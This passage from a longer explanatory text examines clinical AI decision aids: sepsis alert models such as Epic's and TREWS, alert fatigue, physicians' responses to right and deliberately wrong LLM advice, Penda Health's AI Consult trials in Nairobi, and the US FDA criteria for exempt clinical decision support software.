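### Why most alerts are false

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint, tested a widely used model on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of them. The model flagged 62% of the patients who developed sepsis (its sensitivity) and 12.4% of those who did not. Let π be the share of patients who develop sepsis, s the sensitivity and f the share of other patients whom the software flags. Then

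share of flagged patients who have sepsis = s·π / (s·π + f·(1 − π))

In 1,000 hospital stays at these rates, 33 patients develop sepsis. The software flags about 20 of them and misses the other 13. It also flags 120 of the 967 patients without sepsis (12.4%), so only about one in seven flagged patients has it.

The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on how common sepsis is. If 20% of 1,000 patients on a ward developed it, the same software would flag 124 patients with sepsis and 99 without, so most alerts would be correct. At a sepsis rate of 3.3%, the hospital would have to cut the share of patients without sepsis who are flagged from 12.4% to about 2% before even half of the flagged patients had sepsis. Similarly, mistakes made up a large share of the Patriot batteries' engagements in Iraq because threats were rare.

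Counting patients also understates how often alerts interrupt staff, because the software rescores each patient repeatedly. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed the predictions hour by hour, only about 4% of the positive ones were followed by sepsis within eight hours, or 24 false alerts for every true one. If each review took five minutes, staff would spend about two hours reviewing alerts to find one patient.

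Alert fatigue occurs when staff stop responding to alerts because so few need action. It is the opposite of automation bias, but it can begin with a reasonable judgment. At the hourly rate, a nurse who assumes that the next alert is false will be right about 96% of the time, and the harm comes from the other 4%. If staff ignored half of all alerts at random, software that flagged 62% of sepsis patients would draw attention to only 31% of them. Telling staff to take alerts more seriously would bring some of the overlooked patients to their attention, but it would also add many fruitless reviews.

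In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the new disease may have made the model behind the alerts less accurate. It adds that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short of time. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died.

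Hospitals often mute further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. This reduces repeated alerts, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an early false alert, and the mute can then hide a later, correct one.

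### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%) although it flagged 6,971 stays (18%). Its AUC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported.

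Only 843 of the flagged patients had sepsis, and just 183 of those had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would therefore have had to review 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert might have sped up. If they re-examined patients every time the score passed the threshold, they would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis within the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation.

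Epic replied that the researchers had set the threshold low, which would produce more false alarms. But the threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested, and a higher threshold would have missed more cases. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that associated its system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients.

Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted Epic's analysis on its own terms but objected that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which give little indication of when a patient became ill.

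*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), a later Michigan study, used 77,582 hospital stays to measure how well the model predicted sepsis before clinicians had begun to act. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used in assessing sepsis) before the patient met the formal criteria. When the researchers counted only predictions made before any such order, sensitivity fell from 38% to 20% and the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than chance.

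The first version used antibiotics as an input, so some of its alerts probably reflected a suspicion clinicians already had. A doctor who took such an alert as confirmation would be counting her own judgment twice, much as the Patriot crew double-counted the Tornado's missing identification signal. The fall in accuracy may also have occurred because the model has less information earlier in a patient's stay.

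These results are out of date for hospitals that have switched to the second version, which Epic released in 2022 and which hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The new version performed better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It also still performed well when the researchers measured it against clinicians' first orders instead of the formal criteria. When it correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those orders, depending on the site.

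Dutta and colleagues found something similar at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. Under the definition of sepsis that researchers use most, the AUC did not fall when they excluded predictions made after orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded those made after the first lactate order. The newer model therefore seems to depend less on clinicians' suspicions than the old one did, though it probably still does to some extent.

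| Evaluation | Version | Share of cases with sepsis | Sensitivity | Share of flagged cases with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | 1 | 7% | 33% | 12% |
| Kamran and colleagues, before treatment orders | 1 | 4.9% | 20% | 5% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | 2 | 1.8–6.4% | 60% (set by the researchers) | 13–26% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2 | 3.3% | 62% | 14.5% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | 2.9% | 82% | 11.4% |

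The new version detects far more sepsis cases, but most of its alerts are still false. In the four health systems, staff would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

Even the improved sensitivity is somewhat overstated. Epic advises against using the new version's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the 2026 study excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

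The alerts were also live at the four health systems. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis included those orders, so some patients may have been counted as having sepsis partly because of an alert. The rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, which suggests that the effect was small. Tuttle's and Dutta's teams avoided the problem because their hospitals ran the model without showing clinicians the scores.

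A hospital cannot simply copy another's settings, because the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one. None of the three 2026 studies measured whether the new version saves lives.

### TREWS and the clinician's confirmation

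When the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, raises an alert, the clinician opens a page in the patient's record and enters an evaluation that confirms or rejects the suspicion of sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes its use at five hospitals, where it screened 469,419 patient encounters and raised 31,591 alerts, about one for every 15 encounters. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, 73% of them within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. The system's sensitivity was 82%.

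On clinicians' advice, one hospital's version of the software alerted only after a patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. Sepsis is more common among such patients, so the rule raises the share of alerts that are correct, just as moving the software to a higher-risk ward would. It can also delay alerts.

The 38% is the share of evaluated alerts that clinicians confirmed after seeing the software's warning. The Epic studies applied fixed criteria to the records, so their much lower figures are not directly comparable. Some of the clinicians' confirmations could reflect automation bias. The high response rate is stronger evidence that clinicians found the alerts worth their time, although the hospitals may have pressed them to respond.

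Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes*, analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between the patients, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician had confirmed the alert within three hours. If prompt confirmation caused the whole difference, it would prevent about one death for every 30 patients.

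But patients were not randomly assigned to prompt or late confirmation. Clinicians may confirm an alert late because the ward is overstretched or the patient's symptoms are confusing, and either could raise the risk of death even if the alert made no difference. They may also respond fastest to the sickest patients, which would bias the comparison the other way. Statistical adjustment can account for these differences only where the records capture them.

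The comparison also includes only patients who had an alert, so it measures the difference between fast and slow responses to TREWS. A hospital buying the system would want a comparison with hospitals that do not have it, because some clinicians who responded quickly would have recognised the sepsis at about the same time without TREWS.

Later descriptions sometimes omit this distinction. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, October 2026) calls the study a trial and contrasts TREWS with Epic's first version to argue for involving clinicians in design. That may well be good advice, but as Mirugwe acknowledges, the two systems also differed in their data, targets and support from hospitals. The 2026 study of Epic's new version describes its accuracy as generally lower than that reported for TREWS, but did not test the two on the same patients.

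Randomised trials are better evidence for hospitals deciding whether to buy a sepsis alert. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, describes a trial at one centre in Thailand that randomly assigned clusters of patients to care with or without a machine-learning alert. In the alert group, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of reaching the emergency department, compared with about 60% under standard care. Within three hours of arrival, the share was still about 5.5 percentage points higher in the alert group.

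This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but giving antibiotics sooner does not by itself prove that more patients survive. A full account would also count the patients without sepsis who received antibiotics because of a false alert.

Some hospitals put a nurse between the software and the doctor. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, describe two such arrangements. In Sepsis Watch, a rapid-response nurse reviews the model's output and decides whether to escalate. Telesepsis combined automated monitoring with nurse navigators and remote consultations in five emergency departments, where the share of patients who received every element of the standard US sepsis treatment bundle rose from 68.4% to 78.3%. The evaluation compared two periods without randomisation, and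 the software was only one of the changes.

A nurse's review might help by filtering out false alerts before they reach the doctor. Suppose a nurse receives the 140 alerts from 1,000 hospital stays in the earlier example, passes on 90% of the true ones and rejects 80% of the false ones. These rates are invented. The doctor would get 42 alerts, of which 18 would be true, so the share that are true would rise from 14% to 43%. However, the nurse would still have to review all 140 patients, and she would wrongly reject the alerts for two who have sepsis.

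### Treatment advice in a simulated intensive-care unit

A sepsis alert leaves the choice of treatment to the clinician, but researchers are also developing AI systems that recommend doses. A wrong dose can do more direct harm than a false alert. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested how doctors respond to such advice in a simulation suite at Imperial College London.

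Thirty-eight intensive-care physicians each saw six simulated sepsis patients. The room contained a mannequin to examine, a working monitor, a paper chart and a bedside nurse played by a researcher. For each patient, the physician chose a dose of fluids and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed an AI recommendation with explanations, and the physician could revise the doses. Although the researchers had written the recommendations themselves, the physicians had heard that the AI had done well on past data but had not been tested on new patients.

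Four of the six recommendations were safe. The other two were extreme over- or underdoses, such as a large increase in noradrenaline for a patient with damaged heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. The first recommendation was always safe, to give the physicians some trust in the system.

The researchers then asked whether the physician would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out, which is a form of on-the-loop control. Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's summary gives 92% for unsafe recommendations because it also counts cases where the physician did not stop the recommendation but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Festor and colleagues assumed the colleague would have rejected it. Physicians did not stop about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, and in about six of those cases they did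 not ask for help either.

The unsafe advice did make physicians want a second opinion more often, in 57% of cases compared with 40% before they saw any recommendation. Junior physicians wanted one far more often than senior physicians (70% compared with 28%), which suggests that hospitals should not give junior physicians such a system without a senior colleague to call. But participants had no senior colleague to consult in the experiment, so it does not show how often one would have caught the error. In practice, that colleague might also see the AI's recommendation first and be influenced by it.

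In one of the two unsafe cases, the bedside nurse tested the influence of colleagues more directly by making up to three scripted attempts to talk the physician out of stopping the advice. Nearly all the physicians held firm, but two junior ones accepted a recommendation they had planned to stop. Two people are too few to estimate how common this is, but their responses show that a second person does not always add a safeguard.

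Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the 38 physicians and recorded where they looked. These physicians fixed their eyes on the AI screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe, but they did not look more at the explanations or return more often to the patient's chart or monitor. They had already chosen their own doses, so many probably noticed the unsafe advice because it was so different from what they had chosen. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot establish whether the explanations helped.

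These conditions favoured the physicians. They had no time pressure or other patients, they made their own judgment first, and the errors were large. Their initial doses for the same patient varied widely, so a moderately harmful recommendation would often fall within the range of normal practice and be much harder to recognise. One unsafe recommendation in three is also far more than a hospital would tolerate. If only 5% were unsafe and the physicians stopped safe and unsafe recommendations at the same rates, they would stop about 317 of every 1,000, of which only 42 would be unsafe. Like sepsis alerts, their interventions would mostly be false alarms, and a hospital that grew tired of them might make it harder for physicians to stop the system.

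### Diagnosis with a biased model

Festor and colleagues note that in earlier experiments with written cases, explanations had not helped physicians recognise biased models. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment of this kind, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, with 457 US hospital clinicians. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a standard model, and others came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased to rely on an irrelevant feature, such as the patient's age.

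The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to also see explanations, which were X-rays with the areas that had influenced the model highlighted. When the model was biased, the highlights could fall on parts of the image unrelated to the disease, which might have alerted an attentive clinician to the bias.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
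|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about two of the eleven points of accuracy lost to the biased model, a difference that could be due to chance. The loss from biased advice was about four times the gain from standard advice. On these figures, AI without explanations would lower average accuracy if more than about one prediction in five were biased in this way. A hospital might not notice the problem from its overall results if the bias affected only one group of patients, such as the very old.

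The clinicians were answering an online survey and could not examine the patients or order more tests, so they had fewer ways to catch the error than they would at a bedside. Doctors at Imperial could see that a dose was extreme, but a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia looks plausible in an elderly patient with breathing trouble, and a highlighted patch on an X-ray can make it look more so.

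## Language models as diagnostic advisers

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to produce humanlike writing. A doctor can describe a patient to a chatbot and ask what might be wrong. If the chatbot's diagnosis is wrong, a paragraph of fluent reasoning can make it look even more convincing than a highlighted patch on an X-ray does.

A sepsis model draws on the same kinds of data from every patient's record, but a chatbot has only what the clinician types, so the value of its advice depends partly on the question. A doctor who has settled on the wrong diagnosis and asks only how to treat it may get correct advice for a condition the patient doesn't have.

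A chatbot's answer also takes longer to check than a mark on a scan. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot within seconds, but a chatbot may give a diagnosis, several reasons for it and a list of tests, any of which could be wrong. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, uses the term "fluency trap" for the danger that a chatbot's errors sound plausible. Good prose hid weak evidence in this way in the chatbot-assisted report about a Chinese ship.

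### GPT-4 with and without a doctor

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. All of the physicians could use their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The cases came from real patients and were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

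For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the whole answer. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better with GPT-4. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same cases without a physician, its median score was 92%.

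These scores reward complete lists of evidence as well as correct diagnoses, so they are not the share of patients diagnosed correctly. A chatbot can write such lists in seconds, while a physician with nine minutes per case may cut them short. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 in advance, and other clinicians had already picked out the relevant facts about each patient. GPT-4's lead over the physicians without it was also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30 points. Goh and colleagues warned against taking the result as support for letting an LLM diagnose patients without a physician.

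Still, physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored far below GPT-4 itself. They may have asked poor questions, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. Sánchez points out that the trial did not test any of these explanations. The participants had no training in questioning the chatbot, and only 8 of the 50 used one every week. Those who used chatbots more than once a month seemed to gain more from GPT-4 (5 points, compared with none for the others), but the groups were too small to confirm this.

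Whatever the cause, automation bias cannot explain the low scores, because these physicians would have scored higher by relying on the model more.

### Newer models and trained physicians

The trial dates from late 2023, and GPT-4 is now outdated. Later work suggests that the trial's result does not hold for every task or every way of using a chatbot. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* tested 92 physicians on managing patients rather than diagnosing them. GPT-4 significantly improved the physicians' scores, although they still did no better than the model alone.

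Other researchers changed how the physician and the model work together. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on the diagnosis. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested a voice system that made suggestions while the physician was still questioning the patient. According to its review of earlier trials, LLMs may help more when physicians have training in AI or when the software is part of a collaborative routine. The paper also found a sign of over-reliance, plausibly because physicians heard suggestions before forming a view.

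Researchers have not clearly separated the effect of training from the effect of better models. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial with 60 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had been trained to use LLMs. Any larger benefit than in the American trial could therefore come from the training, the newer model, or differences in the physicians and cases between the two trials.

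*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that an LLM's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians recognise rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased answers from the model removed much of this benefit, probably because less experienced physicians were also less able to tell when the advice was wrong.

A more accurate model would have greater potential benefit, but dismissing its advice would also do more harm. No published randomised trial appears to have tested physicians with a model released in 2026, so the gap in accuracy between today's models and the physicians who use them is unknown.

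### Changing an answer after advice

The 2023 participants had to decide when to consult GPT-4 and what to ask. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) instead showed physicians the model's answer directly. It also used GPT-4 as it was in 2023.

Fifty physicians watched a video of an actor describing symptoms that could indicate a heart problem. Half saw a white man and half a Black woman, both reading the same script. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions and could revise each answer after getting advice from GPT-4. For the first two questions, everyone saw the same prepared response. For the other two, physicians chatted with GPT-4 themselves. Some pasted in the whole case, while others asked a narrow question, such as whether a particular drug was unsafe.

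| Patient in the video | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |

Each group's average score rose by about 0.7 points out of four. Much of the gain came from the first question, on which only 12% of physicians initially chose the correct answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department.

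The result shows that physicians will change their minds after seeing an AI system's answer, so stubbornness alone is unlikely to explain the 2024 result. But it does not show that they can tell good advice from bad, because the advice they saw on the first question was correct. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the same case in May 2024, it sometimes wrongly recommended a stress test within two or three days. That advice would have confirmed the mistake of the 62% of physicians who had initially chosen the same answer.

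The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI advice, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. The physicians read the patient's heart tracing themselves, whereas GPT-4 received a written description that pointed out the abnormality. The researchers doubted that this mattered, because the patient's overall risk category would have been the same without that finding.

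### Advice with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested how incorrect advice from a language model affects physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The trial first appeared as a preprint. Its 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically.

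The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them had access to the original recommendations, while the other half had access to a version in which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

| Outcome | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
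|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The 14-point drop is an average over all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the drop on those cases was about 28 points. But physicians who noticed an error may also have begun to doubt the correct recommendations and rejected some of them, which would account for part of the drop.

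As in the mammogram experiment, the comparison group received correct advice rather than none, so the drop probably overstates the harm from the errors. The trial shows that bad advice can mislead physicians even after 20 hours of training, but it cannot show whether the training reduced the problem, because every physician in it was trained.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, reports a second trial, which tested a way to help physicians spot the errors. It used ChatGPT-5.1, the newest model in these trials. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases, and three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Three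 other language models from different families produced the ratings.

Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result is promising because the cues directed attention to particular answers instead of prompting physicians to distrust all of them. But the trial combined two kinds of cue, so it does not show which one helped.

The planted errors may also have made the ratings look more useful than they would be in a hospital. The researchers altered ChatGPT's answers, so other models had a good chance of recognising that something was wrong. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, a model that learned from similar text may make the same one and give the answer a green light. Testing the ratings on ChatGPT's own errors would show how serious the problem is.

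### Stated trust and behaviour

Hospitals often ask staff whether they trust a new tool, which is easier than measuring what they do with it. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) measured both in a pilot study of 59 nurses and 9 physicians. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases with recommendations written by an LLM, 10 correct and 11 deliberately wrong. For each case, they accepted or rejected the recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it was correct.

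Participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale after adjustment. Yet they accepted half of the wrong recommendations they saw (374 of 748). They also rejected 16% of the correct ones (112 of 680), though these 112 include some cases in which they ran out of time.

People can trust advice slightly less on average and still accept it often. Someone whose trust falls from 5 to 4.2 has some doubts but is still above the middle of the scale, and participants could only accept or reject the advice. The averages also do not show that people accepted advice they had recognised as wrong. Some participants may have noticed an error and rejected the recommendation, while others noticed nothing and accepted it.

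An exploratory analysis suggests that when participants found a case difficult, their trust in the advice was a less reliable guide to whether it was correct. If so, doubt is less useful for catching wrong advice in difficult cases, when clinicians most need to catch it.

In the team-accuracy formula, a was 0.48, p was 0.84 and q was 0.50, so participants judged 66% of the recommendations correctly. This is much better than accepting them all, but only because the advice was so poor. If the aid had been right 90% of the time and p and q had stayed the same, participants would have been correct in about 80% of cases, ten points below the aid alone.

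The participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody checked their professional credentials. Most were nurses, who in many workplaces would not make the diagnosis. The cases involved no real patients, and half the participants had only 45 seconds for each one. The 50% acceptance rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often hospital staff would follow wrong advice. The gap between ratings and decisions matters more, because a hospital that measured only trust would miss it.

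Specialists may behave quite differently. Choudhury and colleagues contrast their own results with those of Küper and colleagues, who studied 223 dermatologists in 2025. The dermatologists followed correct AI advice more than incorrect advice, but overall they relied mostly on their own judgment. They were classifying skin images, a task central to their work, so they had a firmer basis for disagreeing with the AI than a nurse reading an unfamiliar case. They may still have ignored some advice that would have corrected a mistake.

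Physicians can also behave differently in real clinics than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined whether physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would be just as similar if the physicians had mostly ignored the chatbot.

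### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built AI Consult, a tool that advises clinicians without waiting for them to ask a question. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, provide most of the network's care. They see patients of all ages with all kinds of complaints, often without a senior colleague to consult. Michigan Public (2026) describes how a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She credited AI Consult and thought she would otherwise have sent the child home.

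The preprint *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of the tool. In the first, clinicians had to press a button to get feedback from an LLM. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The second version, which uses GPT-4o, runs in the background and checks the notes each time the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines.

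The software shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red message for a serious one. Clinicians can open or ignore the yellow bell. They must acknowledge the red message before continuing, but they do not have to follow it. Clinicians enter their own diagnosis before the software comments on it, so its first suggestion cannot anchor them. They also do not have to write a question for the software, although it still depends on what they have written down.

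Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. This was often too late, because the clinician had already explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The team also had to set the threshold for red messages carefully. Early versions flagged missing details in the patient's history so often that clinicians would probably have begun to ignore the red messages, as hospital staff do with sepsis alerts.

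Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in early 2025. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing whether the clinician had used AI. The error rates below are approximations calculated from the relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided |
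|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 36% | 32% | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 55% | 48% | 13% | 14 |

These are large improvements for a tool in everyday use, but the raters saw only the notes. A message about a missing detail may lead a clinician to examine the patient again, or just to write down something she had already checked, which would improve the rating without improving care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

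OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the notes. Several authors worked for OpenAI and others for Penda, so both organisations had an interest in a good result. The random assignment and blind ratings limit how much this could have affected the findings, but an independent trial would still be desirable.

### Getting clinicians to act on the warnings

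In the first month, clinicians who saw the red warnings resolved only slightly more of the underlying problems than clinicians from whom Penda had hidden them. Penda then appointed colleagues to promote the tool, coached individual clinicians and told each one how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The share of unresolved warnings fell substantially.

iAfrica reports that two deaths during the study might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the tool's alerts. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm.

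But a ranking based on unresolved warnings rewards clinicians for clearing warnings, whether or not the warnings are right. It can raise p while lowering q. Penda's reviewers had found the red messages generally sound, so the policy probably did more good than harm. A fairer measure would also give credit for rejecting a bad warning.

The share of visits in which the software initially showed a red message fell from 45% to 35% over the study. Korom and colleagues think clinicians learned to avoid the mistakes, which would be the opposite of deskilling. Clinicians may also have learned to write notes that the software wouldn't flag. Comparing how well they treat patients with the tool switched off, before and after months of using it, would help distinguish these explanations.

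### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether the tool improved patients' health. None of the authors lists an affiliation with OpenAI, but three work for Penda. Between April and July 2025, the trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

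Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the comparison group. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group. The trial therefore did not establish a benefit to patients, and its results make a large benefit unlikely.

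This is consistent with the earlier fall in errors. Most patients at these clinics recover whatever the clinician does. If treatment failures fell by 13%, in line with the earlier reduction in treatment errors, the rate would drop from 20 to about 17 per 1,000 patients. The trial was too small to detect a drop of that size reliably, and its estimated range (from 13 fewer failures to 1 more per 1,000) includes it. Two weeks is also too short to see the benefit of recognising a condition such as high blood pressure.

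Notes were better in the AI group, and the odds that experts rated the diagnosis as appropriate were 74% higher. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* puts this result in its headline. But the trial found no clear improvement in specific decisions, such as whether to prescribe antibiotics for a fever or start treatment for high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model, but the 4 cents doesn't include building and maintaining the tool.

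The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of those involved advice they had rated safe and appropriate, because they rated only 82 alerts neutral or worse.

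The bigger problem in this clinic network seems to have been that clinicians relied too little on the tool's warnings. The figures do not prove algorithm aversion, because clinicians may have disagreed with the advice, lacked time to act on it or known that the patient could not afford another test. Unlike the earlier study, the trial had no incentives to follow the alerts, which may have weakened the tool's effect.

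A review of red alerts cannot reveal omission errors, because it covers only cases where the software flagged a problem. A clinician who takes a green tick as approval may stop looking for problems the software missed. To measure this, researchers would have to compare the problems missed in visits with green ticks to those missed in visits where clinicians saw no ticks.

Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to do better than GPT-4o, and Penda designed the tool so that the model can be replaced without rebuilding the rest. But most of the red alerts were already good, and clinicians fully followed only a fifth of them. A more accurate model would leave most of the gap between good alerts and followed ones unless Penda also made the advice easier to act on during a visit that typically lasts 11 minutes.

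## Rules and standards for clinical decision aids

In the United States, how freely a company can sell a tool like AI Consult depends partly on whether clinicians can check its advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software for diagnosing or treating disease, but in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision aids from the legal definition of a device. FDA does not review these aids before sale, and developers usually judge for themselves whether their product qualifies for this exclusion.

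### The US test for exempt software

An aid is exempt only if it meets all four of the criteria that FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

1. Inputs: it does not analyse medical images, raw signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. Information: it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
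3. Recommendations: it supports or advises a health professional, rather than a patient, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Independent review: it enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she is not meant to rely primarily on them.

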